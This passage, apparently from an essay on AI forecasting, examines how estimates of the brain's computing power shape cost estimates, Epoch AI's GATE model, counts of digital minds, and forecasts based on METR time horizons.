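The choice of brain figure greatly affects the estimated cost of running AI. In 2023 a dollar of rented chip time bought roughly 1e18 FLOP, so $25 an hour bought about 7e15 FLOP/s. A system that needed 1e15 FLOP/s would have cost less than $4 an hour, while one that needed 1e20 FLOP/s would have cost $360,000 an hour.

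Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think there is an 80% chance that AI's computing requirement will be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction, and they expect hardware to improve by at most about a hundredfold. Suppose the requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and $25 an hour eventually buys 7e17 FLOP/s. The chance that the system can run for $25 an hour is then about 20% if the curve is centred on 3e20 FLOP/s, close to their estimate of 16%, and about 80% if it is centred on 1e15 FLOP/s.

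The paper's overall probability of 0.4% would then rise to 2%. Building enough chips and power plants, which the paper gives a 46% chance, would also be easier, but even if it were certain, the total would be only a little over 4%. So the corrected figure undermines the "<1%" in the title, but the low estimate depends mostly on other steps, such as inventing the algorithms and avoiding wars.

### How much computing the last tasks need

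*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, uses the computing power available for training and running AI to estimate what share of human work AI can do. It assumes that running AI on the hardest tasks takes about 3e16 FLOP/s. It reaches this figure by raising a brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, on the grounds that brains are efficient.

Whether that reason is sound depends on what "efficient" means. If it means that the brain uses little energy, the reason is irrelevant, because a chip that uses more energy per operation doesn't need more operations. If it means that the brain's methods achieve more per operation than human-made software will, an increase makes sense as an allowance, like Cotra's, for what people can build.

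With a lower figure, each automated worker would need less computing power. On computers totalling 1e21 FLOP/s, about 33,000 AI workers could do the hardest tasks at 3e16 FLOP/s each, and a million could do them at 1e15. The effect on forecast dates would be smaller. If effective compute for running AI also grew 10.7-fold per year, it would make up a 30-fold difference in about a year and a half. Users of *GATE* can change the default requirements for full automation.

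### Counting digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, predicts how many AI systems will have traits that make them candidates for moral consideration. In one of two approaches, Shiller starts with the computing power of future AI chips, assumes some share of it will go to digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals at 1e15 FLOP/s per mind.

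This use is the closest of the three to what Carlsmith estimated, because Shiller means the computing power of a brain-like system. But the figure doesn't fit Shiller's own definition of a digital mind, which relies on observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. A chatbot could have these traits without resembling a brain inside, so the relevant number is the FLOP/s the chatbot itself uses.

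Shiller expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. If 300 million of them ran constantly at 1e15 FLOP/s each, they would need the computing power of 300 million H100s. At 4e12 FLOP/s each, the rate for a language model the size of DeepSeek-V3, they would need only 1.2 million H100s. Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds, and the 4e12 figure strengthens that conclusion. A figure of 1e17 would weaken it, because the same chips could run only a hundredth as many minds as at 1e15.

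### Forecasts that no longer need the brain

In 2020, few AI systems did anything like a professional's work, so the brain was one of the only examples forecasters could measure. Now they can extrapolate from AI systems themselves. The research organisation METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the tasks the system can usually complete. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

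The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to judge when AI will speed up its own development. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the group guessed that this would begin in earnest when the horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. Such a forecast doesn't need an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. Its main uncertainties are how fast the horizon will keep growing and how well METR's tasks represent real work.

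Alexander also uses METR's results to test Cotra's anchors, arguing that they rule out a horizon of seconds because AI systems can already do longer tasks without being transformative. This doesn't quite follow, because METR's horizon is the length of task a trained system can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. A model trained mostly to predict the next word, with about a second of experience per data point, may still be able to work for hours. If so, its success makes a short training horizon more plausible.

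Epoch AI's data on spending, chips and algorithms come from AI companies' actual progress, so forecasters can use them without any assumption about neurons. But its *GATE* model also requires an estimate of how much computing power would automate every task, including those that no AI system can do yet. There is no working system to measure for those tasks, so the estimate still starts from brain figures.
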